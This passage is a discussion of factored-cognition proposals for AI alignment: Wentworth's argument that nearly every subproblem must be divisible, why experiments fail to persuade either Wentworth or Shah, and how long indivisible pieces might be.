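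Wentworth stresses that a plan to align AI by splitting problems has to work on nearly every subproblem it meets. If the plan involves 300 subproblems and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them are is only about 5 per cent. This standard is fair, since Ought itself asked whether a tree could match one person's long work on essentially all important tasks.

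This helps explain why the same experiments persuade neither side. People or machines can divide the work of writing an encyclopedia article or a formal proof, but this doesn't persuade Wentworth, who never denied that some kinds of work can be divided. Shah isn't persuaded when a few inexperienced people fail to divide a puzzle, because he never expected them to succeed.

In a less demanding version of the plan, workers split what they can and give the rest to someone with more time. Whether this works depends on how long the largest indivisible piece takes. Fifteen minutes would suit Ought's original design, and Yudkowsky understood Christiano to allow a day. Byrnes's work on lasers and algorithms may have needed months of accumulated knowledge. Pieces that long provide few training examples, and anyone who has to check a month of an expert's reasoning faces the original problem of an answer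 she can't judge.
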